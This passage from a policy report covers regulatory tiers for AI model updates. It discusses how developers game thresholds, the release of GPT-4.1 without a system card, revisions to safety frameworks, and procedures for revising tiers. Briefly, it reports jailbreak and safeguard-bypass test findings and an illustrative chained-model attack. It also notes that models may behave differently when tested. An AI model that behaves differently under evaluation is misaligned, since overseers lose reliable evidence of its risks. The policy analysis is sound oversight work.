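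The EU Code comes close to requiring periodic full review, although the developer conducts the review itself. For its most capable models on the market, a developer must send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, based on a full risk assessment. The developer must also outline its plans for developing the model over the next six months, which gives the office some warning of how a series of updates may change the model.

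Samwald and colleagues allow three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

The exception for an upcoming release could leave a gap. Once the new model is out, the old one may no longer be among the developer's most capable, so the six-month requirement may never apply to it again, even if it still has millions of users and keeps receiving updates. The Code's general duty to reassess would remain, but it would lead to a reassessment only if someone noticed a reason for one.

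### Changes that interact

A developer may retrain a model, give it a new tool and open it to more customers in the same month. Regulatory Guide 1.174 lets nuclear operators submit related changes as one request, but they should evaluate each change separately and then the whole package. An operator that later changes one part should check whether the rest is still acceptable. AI reviewers need the same rule. They might let a model use a web browser because a filter blocks dangerous instructions, and six months later the developer might ask to relax that filter.

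The FDA also asks device manufacturers to look for unintended consequences. For example, a new sterilisation method may affect a device's materials, and a change in materials may affect how well the device works.

AGG explains that a manufacturer making several changes at once may immediately introduce the ones that don't need clearance, provided they can work independently of those that do. AI developers would often find it hard to judge whether two changes are independent. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o, for example, looked beneficial individually.

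Reviewers can't test every combination of features, because ten features that a developer can switch on or off have 1,024 combinations. Reviewers should test the combination that most users will get and the most permissive one that the developer allows. Customers who connect their own tools can still create combinations that nobody has reviewed.

### Several models and several developers

A person can also combine models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out. In an invented example, an attack requires finding a flaw and then exploiting it. Model A finds flaws 60% of the time and exploits them 10% of the time, while model B's rates are reversed. Each model alone completes the attack in 6% of attempts (0.6 × 0.1). An attacker who uses A to find the flaw and B to exploit it succeeds 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6).

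The EU Code lists interaction with other AI models as a possible source of systemic risk, but a developer can't easily test its model together with the unprotected version of a competitor's. A regulator with access to both could. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so instead of testing every pair, it would be more practical to test each new model with the existing model that is strongest in the skill the new one lacks.

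Risk can also build up across developers when each model stays just below a boundary. Suppose a regulator lets any new model score up to two points above the best one on the market, because so small an increase seems to add little danger. Six developers, each taking one two-point step in turn, could raise the best score by 12 points. Comparing each model with a fixed danger threshold would prevent this.

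The Code already exempts developers from its security measures for a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. This exemption is reasonable, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, but it means that one company's release can reduce another company's duties.

Even if every model stays below a fixed limit, the total risk can grow with the number of models. The NRC's limits have the same weakness, because they apply to one reactor at a time. A hundred reactors that each had a core damage frequency of 100 in a million per year would together average one core damage accident per century.

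For AI, adding the models' risks together could overstate the total. If the same criminals would be content with any of six similar models, the sixth probably adds few attacks. But attackers need only one model with broken safeguards. If each of the six independently has a 10% chance of having a working universal jailbreak in a given month, the chance that at least one has one is 47%. The regulator could lower the boundary as more models approached it, but developers would then face stricter rules because of their competitors' releases.

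### When the model stays the same

A model can become more dangerous without any update if attackers find better tools or people start using it for more important work. Such changes also cause problems for statistical rules. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that standard methods for limiting errors over many tests work only if the data keep coming from the same distribution. Both a medical program's patients and the people who misuse an AI model may change over time.

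Retesting the reference model keeps a comparison fair, but it can hide cumulative change. In the draft change plan, the reviewed model scored 40% on hacking tasks and the limit was 43%. Suppose a year later, better tools raise the same model's score to 48%, and an update scores 49%. The update is only one point above its reference, but both now score well above the level the reviewers accepted. A regulator should therefore check each new score against the original limit as well as the reference model's latest score.

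The Code's exception for unchanged models is weak for the same reason. It removes the regular check when a change in the outside world would be easiest to miss. The regulator could instead require a short retest of unchanged models every six months with the best current tools.

Some risks don't come from any one model, so even a perfect record of every model's changes would leave them out. If most hospitals and banks came to depend on the same few models, one fault could disrupt them all at once. Staff might also lose the skills they need to notice an AI system's mistakes. Under the Code, each developer must report information that helps the AI Office judge whether the developer's model materially changes the wider risks. This includes information about a new training technique that other companies could use. But the Code doesn't require anyone to combine these reports. A regulator would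 have to assess the whole market separately, using incident reports and usage data as well as test scores.

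## How tier boundaries are gamed

A regulator can add up cumulative changes only if developers report them honestly. A developer can save weeks by keeping a model on the lighter track, and officials sometimes have their own reasons to put a model on the wrong track. AI rules are too new to have produced much evidence of either problem, but other fields have decades of it.

### French firms with 49 employees

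A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and take on several smaller duties. In tax returns, the number of firms peaks at 48 or 49 employees and then drops. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012) used this kind of pattern to estimate how much the rules cost the economy.

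Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, note that a later version of that work put the cost at 3.4% of GDP, or €92 billion in 2019. When they measured the size of the same firms using social security records, which list every employee, the peak disappeared. Many employers had apparently grown past the threshold but reported fewer employees than they had.

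The legal trigger for a works council was a different number from the one on the tax return. It counts full-time equivalents over many months, and nobody can calculate it exactly without the details of every contract. In practice, whether a firm set up a works council depended on the size it had declared, and a false declaration carried no real penalty. The researchers therefore think the rules may cost less than earlier studies found, since those studies assumed firms obeyed them.

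An AI developer could train a smaller model to stay below a compute threshold, or train a larger one and underreport the compute it used. Training a smaller model would give up some capability, but underreporting has no downside for the developer unless somebody checks. A regulator should therefore compare the reported figure with an independent source, such as bills from the cloud company that supplied the chips.

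Looking for a peak just below the threshold wouldn't work as well for AI, because so few models come near it. If twelve models fell within a factor of two of a compute threshold, and each was equally likely to land on either side, nine or more would land below it about 7% of the time by chance.

### "Routine maintenance" at American power plants

The long US dispute over air pollution permits is about what counts as a small change. Under a 1977 law, anyone who builds a large new source of pollution, or makes a major modification to an old one, must first get a permit and install modern pollution controls. Owners of existing plants could put off the controls until they made such a modification. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempted "routine maintenance, repair, and replacement", but its 1980 rules didn't define "routine".

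The exemption let owners avoid expensive pollution controls. GAO's *Air Pollution* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors, puts the cost of the most effective nitrogen oxide controls at $108 million to $129 million for a typical coal-fired unit. Owners decided for themselves whether a project needed a permit, and in many cases no regulator reviewed the decision. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), utilities began to spread out the rebuilding of old plants to fit their routine maintenance schedules. Congress had expected the old units to add controls or close. But 1,485 units that had started up by 1978 were still running in 2010, and 86% of them lacked the most effective nitrogen oxide controls.

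The EPA began investigating coal-fired plants in 1996. By 2012, according to GAO, the agency had investigated 831 units and alleged violations at 467 of them (56%). It had also reached 22 settlements covering 263 units, whose owners agreed to install about $12.8 billion of controls.

These figures probably overstate deliberate evasion, because allegations aren't proof and judges disagreed about the rule. *U.S. v. Ohio Edison and U.S. v. Duke Energy* (Friedland and McAfee, 2003) describes two federal rulings from August 2003, in which one court accepted the EPA's narrow reading of "routine" and another rejected it three weeks later. In a later case, the U.S. District Court (2014) found that projects at two plants were routine and that the owners weren't liable on any claim.

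The permit rule also discouraged some useful work. The Congressional Research Service reports that a 2002 EPA review found that the rule had impeded projects to make existing plants safer, more reliable and more efficient. An AI regulator that leaves "minor update" undefined should expect some developers to stretch the term and others to put off improvements because they can't tell whether they need a review.

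### Six moves open to an AI developer

| Move | Sign that reveals it | Rule that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Staying just under a compute figure | A run stops just short of the line, or the total leaves out later training | Count all training, check it against outside records, and test any model that matches a covered one |
| Splitting one advance into several releases | Several small updates follow one internal plan | Compare each release with the last fully reviewed model |
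| Calling a model minor | The developer advertises a large gain and tells the regulator it is small | Require test results to support the label |
| Testing with weak elicitation | Outsiders soon get much higher scores than the developer did | Set minimum time and tools, and have the regulator repeat some tests |
| Choosing a convenient reference model | The reference isn't the new model's closest reviewed ancestor, or differs from one danger to the next | Use the closest reviewed ancestor unless the regulator agrees to another |
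| Moving a capability into tools | The model's own score stays flat while the product does much more | Test the model with the strongest tools the developer supplies |

The choice of reference model can determine whether a new model passes. In a hypothetical example, a developer has two fully reviewed models. The public one scores 30% on hacking tasks, and the other, which only vetted partners can use, scores 42%. A new public model that scores 41% would pass if compared with the restricted model but fail if compared with the public one. But reviewers accepted the 42% score only because so few people could use that model.

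There is no public evidence that any developer has sized a model to stay below a legal threshold. De Mooy warns that developers can structure their compute to fall under a threshold, but doesn't name a case. LawAI considers training compute hard to game, and sees distilled and derivative models as the main weakness. GPT-5's reportedly low compute is probably due to the change in training methods described earlier, not an attempt to avoid a threshold. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because developers rarely publish their compute figures.

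Weak elicitation is a known problem, but an outsider can't easily tell a deliberately weak test from a rushed one. Models may also behave differently when tested. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and methods may reveal more capabilities later. The safety margin proposed earlier is based on the same assumption, and it works whatever the developer's motives.

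No documented case shows a developer splitting releases, picking a convenient reference or moving capabilities into tools to avoid a review, perhaps because few AI rules yet give developers a reason to. Calling a model minor is different, because OpenAI publicly gave a model's lower status as its reason for publishing less about it.

### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. When asked, a spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model" and wouldn't get a separate system card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

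OpenAI had an argument for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. It had released GPT-4.5 two months earlier, and it claimed only that GPT-4.1 beat some of its existing models on certain tests. No law required a system card, and a company that publishes a long report on every model may have less time to examine the most dangerous ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated the day after the launch, explains that more frequent releases call for quick tests that staff can run often and occasional deeper checks.

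The label "not a frontier model" describes a model's general rank, which is little help in judging any one danger. GPT-4.1 did best mainly on programming tests, and programming is close to the skills a hacker needs. OpenAI's launch page reports that paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. That is a good reason to check whether GPT-4.1 is also better at breaking into websites, though it doesn't show that it is.

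The label also does not cover safeguards. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding such problems, so its result needs independent confirmation.

Some safety scores were available by the time GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT in May. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported that the model scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, which was worse than GPT-4o-mini and o3. GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on jailbreak prompts from people. Even these mixed results would have been more useful to customers at launch than the claim that the model wasn't at the frontier.

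The missing system card shows that a developer could decide a model's status by itself and, for a time, leave outsiders with little evidence to check the decision. It doesn't show that OpenAI skipped its internal tests or chose the label to avoid them. The decision list for changes set out earlier would have required at least a short test of GPT-4.1's dangerous abilities and refusals before release. OpenAI could still have called the model minor, but it would have had to show the results.

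Legal definitions don't fully prevent gaming. OpenAI's newer governance framework covers models as defined by California and EU law, which rely partly on compute, while its Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on a compute figure. A model just below the legal threshold could therefore escape legally enforceable duties and remain subject only to the company's own policy.

### Moves open to reviewers and governments

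Reviewers under pressure to meet a target can approve models without enough scrutiny. One sign is a cluster of approvals just before the deadline, as has happened at the FDA. Another is that reviewers send a smaller share of models to full review when their workload rises. An agency that publishes how fast it works should also publish how often later checks overturn its decisions, so that managers can see more than speed.

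A government can also widen the lighter track until it covers most of the cases the full review was meant for. The air pollution dispute is a clear warning of this, though the wide use of the FDA's expedited routes isn't in itself evidence of it.

In October 2003 the EPA decided that replacing equipment with its equivalent was routine, and so needed no permit, if it cost less than 20% of the value of the whole generating unit. The unit also had to keep its basic design and continue to meet its emission limits. A new coal-fired plant could cost $800 million, so an owner could spend almost $160 million on a project without a permit. If each project counted separately, five of them could replace nearly the whole plant.

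The EPA Office of Inspector General's *New Source Review Rule Change Harms EPA's Ability to Enforce* (2004) found little basis for the 20% figure. The agency's enforcement officials had wanted a limit of no more than 0.75%, or $6 million for the same plant. They estimated that a limit of 2% would end most of their cases against coal-fired utilities, and 5% would end all of them.

The EPA office that wrote the rule replied that the rule gave owners more certainty and applied only to future projects. But three of the nine utilities then in court with the EPA argued that the new rule should end or shrink the cases against them, and the head of enforcement decided not to bring new cases under the old rule. The EPA called its Office of Inspector General's draft report inaccurate and incomplete, and the next head of enforcement supported the new rule. A federal appeals court suspended the new rule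 in December 2003 and struck it down in March 2006, in an opinion by Rogers (2006).

Before widening an AI fast track, a regulator should apply the proposed boundary to past models and publish a list of those that would have avoided full review. If the list included most of the models that had caused concern, the change would be hard to defend as a technical adjustment.

A government can weaken a review without moving the tier boundary. In May 2026 the EPA proposed to let owners build more of a plant before they have a permit, as long as those parts don't emit pollution, according to SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Proposes Revisions to New Source Review Permit Regulations* (2026). That could save time with little direct harm to the air. But regulators find it harder to refuse an owner who has spent heavily on a half-built plant, or an AI developer that has announced a launch date and signed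 up customers.

Officials can also favour or punish particular firms. The withdrawal of Fable 5 shows that the US government can act against one company's model without publishing a standard. De Mooy adds that about 100 organisations have early access to models, and that nobody has published how officials choose them. The secrecy and the selective action are well documented, but it is only a suspicion that officials acted to punish Anthropic or help a competitor.

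The clearest sign of favouritism would be two similar models, with similar results and safeguards, being put on different tracks. Outsiders can't look for such pairs while the results are secret, but an inspector general with access to classified files could. De Mooy would also require a written reason for every decision, an appeal to a different government authority, a public log of waivers and extensions, and yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, for how long and with what outcome.

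### Comparing the remedies

An anti-avoidance clause lets a regulator disregard an arrangement whose main purpose was to escape full review. This is useful against tricks nobody foresaw, but purpose is hard to prove, and a developer can nearly always give a commercial reason for releasing a model in stages. Where possible, tier rules should not depend on purpose. If the regulator compares every release with the last fully reviewed model, the developer's reason for splitting an advance into several releases doesn't matter.

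Fast-track models can be picked at random for full review, even when no one suspects a problem. For a hosted model, the review can happen after release, so an honest developer loses little by being picked. Open-weight models need the review before release.

In the earlier staffing illustration, fifty models a year took the lighter track and two of them were dangerous. A random audit that gave five of the fifty full review would include at least one dangerous model only 19% of the time, so audits are a poor way to catch individual models. They are better at deterring false claims and measuring how often the lighter track goes wrong. That measurement is slow, because even if 25 audits found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 11%.

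Penalties and audits depend on each other. Suppose a developer gains $20 million by getting a model onto the wrong track, only an audit could expose this, and an audit succeeds 90% of the time. The fine has to be large enough to outweigh the developer's chance of escaping detection.

| Share of fast-track models audited (illustrative) | Yearly cost of the audits | Fine at which cheating stops paying |
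|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.0 million | $222 million |
| 20% | $1.9 million | $111 million |
| 50% | $4.8 million | $44 million |

At $1 million a day, the minimum in the 2025 Senate bill described earlier, a fine would take more than seven months to reach $222 million. Suspending a developer from the expedited track for a year might deter it more, and wouldn't require a court to set an amount.

Heavy penalties are unfair when the boundary is vague, as the conflicting rulings on power plants show. They should apply to developers that hide results, report false figures or ignore a clear rule. A developer that gives the regulator all the facts and asks for a ruling in advance shouldn't face a penalty if the ruling later proves wrong.

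The quickest remedy is to let reviewers move a model up to full review when something looks wrong. This works against every tactic in the table above, including weak elicitation, which no definition can rule out. But an official with a grudge could abuse this power, so reviewers should have to give a technical reason in writing within a few days, and the developer should be able to appeal to someone outside the agency. Moving a model down to the lighter track should also require a written reason, because a favour to one company is less likely to draw a complaint than an unfair move up.

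## How tiers are revised

The regulator needs a way to change the boundary between tiers, as well as a way to move a single model to full review. If the boundary is out of date, moving one model corrects that case, but reviewers will repeat the mistake with new models.

### Why a boundary goes out of date

A boundary can become too strict and too lenient at the same time. It becomes too strict when once-rare abilities become common and reviewers know how to handle them. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations originally covered only the leading models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months.

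The boundary becomes too lenient when more efficient methods let developers build dangerous models below it. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, a developer could match it with fewer than 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

LawAI considers it entirely plausible that a threshold will cover ordinary models while missing dangerous ones. Raising the EU's compute threshold to 10²⁶ would exempt many ordinary models, but also more of the efficient, dangerous ones. A higher threshold is therefore safe only if a capability test can still bring in models below it.

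Capability tests go out of date too. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. By 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That is the fairest comparison because the model was run on the foundation's standard software. On other software with OpenAI-designed features, the same model scored 99.9% on the same day. A rule that sets a tier boundary at a certain score therefore also has to specify the software.

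METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. A regulator couldn't enforce a tier boundary at 40 hours until someone wrote harder tasks.

Neither test measures a specific danger, but a hacking test can become too easy in the same way. That would also make comparisons with a reference model unreliable. If the reference model scores 98%, its successor can score at most two points higher, so the successor would stay within a five-point limit however dangerous it was.

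### Who can move the line

| Rule | Who can change it | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | European Commission | Consulting national experts, then giving Parliament and the Council three to six months to object |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Secretary and Congress | A proposed rule, then a joint resolution that becomes law |
| California's SB 53 | State legislature | A new law, after a state department's yearly review |
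| Executive Order 14409 | NSA director, after consulting other officials | No public step |
| A developer's own framework | The developer | Sometimes a published reason |

The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without requiring a full new law. Under Article 97 of the Act, the change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months.

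The EU has still been slow. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission would brief member states in September on its plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their companies. A year later, the official text still had 10²⁵. The objection period can't explain this delay, because it starts only after the Commission adopts a change.

The Commission can also move individual models. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it meets the criteria. If the Commission itself designated the model as posing systemic risk, the provider can ask for reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk.

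The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises automatically as models improve (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). This keeps attention on the frontier, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous after a better model comes out.

U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Hawley-Blumenthal bill with the fines of $1 million a day mentioned earlier, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but both houses of Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, and the president would normally have to sign it. That is as hard as passing an ordinary law, and the bill has no fast procedure for it. This process can be slow. The bill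 itself hadn't moved beyond its first committee referral by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

The bill's testing programme would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date forces lawmakers to revisit the rules, but if they can't agree, the review of models ends.

California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature, but it can't change the definitions itself.

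The federal framework could change fastest. The order sets no review schedule and doesn't require officials to announce a new threshold, so a change could surprise even a developer that has been through the process before. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that nobody has to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place, so outsiders couldn't infer the new threshold from past decisions either.

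### Developers that rewrite their own rules

A developer can change its own safety framework in a day. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies and compared the changes with each company's explanation to see how openly developers revise their frameworks.

Eight of the revisions came with an explanation, but readers could not have identified 64% of the important changes from these explanations (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). For about half of these missed changes, the explanation mentioned the general subject but not what had changed. The other half were not mentioned. Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but not that it had removed the example of a twofold speed-up from one threshold for AI research.

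Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. Counting all of them as strengthenings would reduce weakenings to just under half of all changes. Companies were also less open about weakenings. They did not identify 70% of them, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

Language models did most of the initial coding, and no second person checked it independently. The models were all versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Coders disagreed most about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, so the 64% is less certain than its interval suggests.

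The most important example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's capability thresholds and safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, made 86 important changes. Fifty-six weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one and 26 were new. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening commitments it had made on its own, but readers could not identify 58 of the changes from that explanation. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit for most revisions, but it didn't for this one.

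SB 53 requires large developers to publish a changed framework and a justification within 30 days. The EU Code requires a changelog that covers how and why the framework changed. As Zhu points out, a company can satisfy either rule with a general account. He would also require a list of every important change and its direction. This improvement seems easy to make, since the company already has both versions. A regulator that relies on a developer's own thresholds should go further and approve any weakening before it applies to a model.

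### What should move a model up or down

| Evidence | Direction | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | Up | The cause may be one customer's setup, not the model |
| Better elicitation | Up | Other models near the boundary need the same retest |
| Wider access | Up | The model's test scores won't change |
| Safe record | Down | Rare harms may not have had time to occur |
| Stronger defences | Down | They may protect only well-funded organisations |
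| Equal ability already public | Down | The other model may be better protected or harder to use |

New evidence can affect one model or a whole class. A filter that fails because of a programming mistake affects one product. A new prompting method that adds eight points to one model's hacking score may work on others, so reviewers should retest every model less than eight points below the tier boundary, and some a little further below.

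A clean record is weaker evidence of a model's safety than it seems. LawAI suggests that a model might earn an exemption if it hasn't materially contributed to a risk after months of use. But a hypothetical model that leads to one serious attack every two years on average has a 78% chance of getting through its first six months without one. The clean record may also be due to the higher tier's safeguards, in which case removing them would make an attack more likely. Reviewers should relax one safeguard at a time and watch what happens.

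### Two FDA precedents

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Most class II devices go through clearance, while class III devices generally need premarket approval. The agency can move a type of device between classes as evidence accumulates.

The FDA didn't move surgical mesh for pelvic organ prolapse from class II to the stricter class III until January 2016, although it had warned of complications in 2008 and announced in 2011 that serious ones were not rare. Surgeons implant this mesh through the vagina to support organs that have slipped out of place. The FDA had been clearing such products since 2002. After the move, manufacturers had 30 months to apply for approval of products already on sale. In April 2019 the FDA ordered the last of them off the market because their manufacturers hadn't shown that they were reasonably safe and effective.

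More than ten years passed between the first warning and the final withdrawal. An AI regulator can't wait that long, so it needs the power to tighten the rules temporarily while it gathers evidence for a permanent change.

In May 2022, the FDA moved many HIV diagnostic tests from class III down to class II. Laboratories had used such tests for decades and knew how they could fail. Manufacturers still had to meet specific conditions, including accuracy standards, and the change didn't cover tests for screening donated blood. An AI regulator could similarly lower the tier for one use of a familiar kind of model while keeping full review for another.

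### When competitors offer the same ability

Developers can argue that their model adds little risk because people can already get the same ability elsewhere. Anthropic made this argument about Fable 5 after the government acted against it.

The argument is strongest when the existing model has open weights and weak safeguards, because nobody can withdraw it. The ability must also be the same in practice. If the older model needs a skilled user and a week of work, a new one that lets a beginner do the same task in an hour adds a lot of risk.

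It is weaker when a competitor's model is hosted, because the competitor or the government can still fix that model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three similar models each receive 10,000 dangerous requests a month and block 99% of them, so 300 get through in total. If one company then relaxes its filter to 97%, the total rises to 500.

| What happens next (illustrative) | Dangerous requests getting through |
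|---|---|
| Attackers stay with their usual model | 500 |
| All attackers switch to the weaker filter | 900 |
| The other two companies also relax to 97% | 900 |

If every attacker switches, the other two companies can relax their filters without adding to the total, but if attackers stay put, relaxing them adds 400 requests. The argument therefore depends on how easily attackers can switch, which a developer should have to show. Even if every attacker switches, the regulator would do better to make the first company restore its filter, which would bring the total back to 300, but only if the other two have kept theirs.

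Developers have started to write this argument into their policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

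Both companies have a reasonable concern, since a careful developer that stops alone may lose its customers to a careless one. But if each company is allowed to relax when another does, the least careful one sets the standard for all. A regulator can prevent this by accepting the argument only for abilities that can no longer be withdrawn, and never as a reason to skip the tests.

### A revision procedure

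The numbers of days and months below are suggestions.

1. **Trigger events.** The regulator decides within 30 days whether to revise the boundary after a serious incident, a jailbreak that works on several models, a large gain from new elicitation methods, or the release of a cheap model that matches a covered one. It replaces a test once reviewed models score above 80%. Developers would have to report incidents for this to work. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, wants such reporting alongside tests before release.
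2. **A fixed calendar.** The regulator reviews every boundary twice a year even if nothing has gone wrong. If the length of task that models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold between yearly reviews but less than threefold between half-yearly ones. Forecasts would help with planning. A proposal described in Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* would have developers estimate when a future model will exceed the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached.
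3. **Published reasons.** The regulator publishes the proposed line, its evidence and the past models that would change tiers, then takes comments for 30 days. Classified test questions can stay secret. A purpose clause in the law, as LawAI suggests, would stop officials from stretching a rule about extreme risks to cover ordinary chatbots.
4. **Faster tightening than loosening.** In an emergency, the regulator can lower the line immediately, but the change lapses after 90 days unless the regulator completes the ordinary procedure. Raising the line always waits for comments, because nobody can recall open weights released under a mistaken exemption.
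5. **An overlap between tests.** Before retiring a test, reviewers run the old and new ones on the same models. Otherwise a change of test could move the boundary without anyone noticing.

The regulator must also decide what to do about models already on the market. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. Two years is reasonable for completing new paperwork but much too long for addressing a newly discovered danger, and many of these models will have been replaced by then.

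The Act is more lenient towards existing "high-risk" systems, such as software for recruitment or credit decisions. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems on the market before the rules apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A similar exemption for frontier models would give developers a reason to avoid making major repairs to old models.

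When a boundary becomes stricter, a hosted model that is newly above it should get a short test within 30 days and a full review within 90. The developer could keep selling it with stronger safeguards in the meantime, unless the short test showed a danger that those safeguards couldn't contain. Developers that followed the old rule shouldn't face penalties for it. Copies of an open-weight model can't be recalled, but software companies, hospitals and other likely targets can still learn from a late review what they need to defend against.
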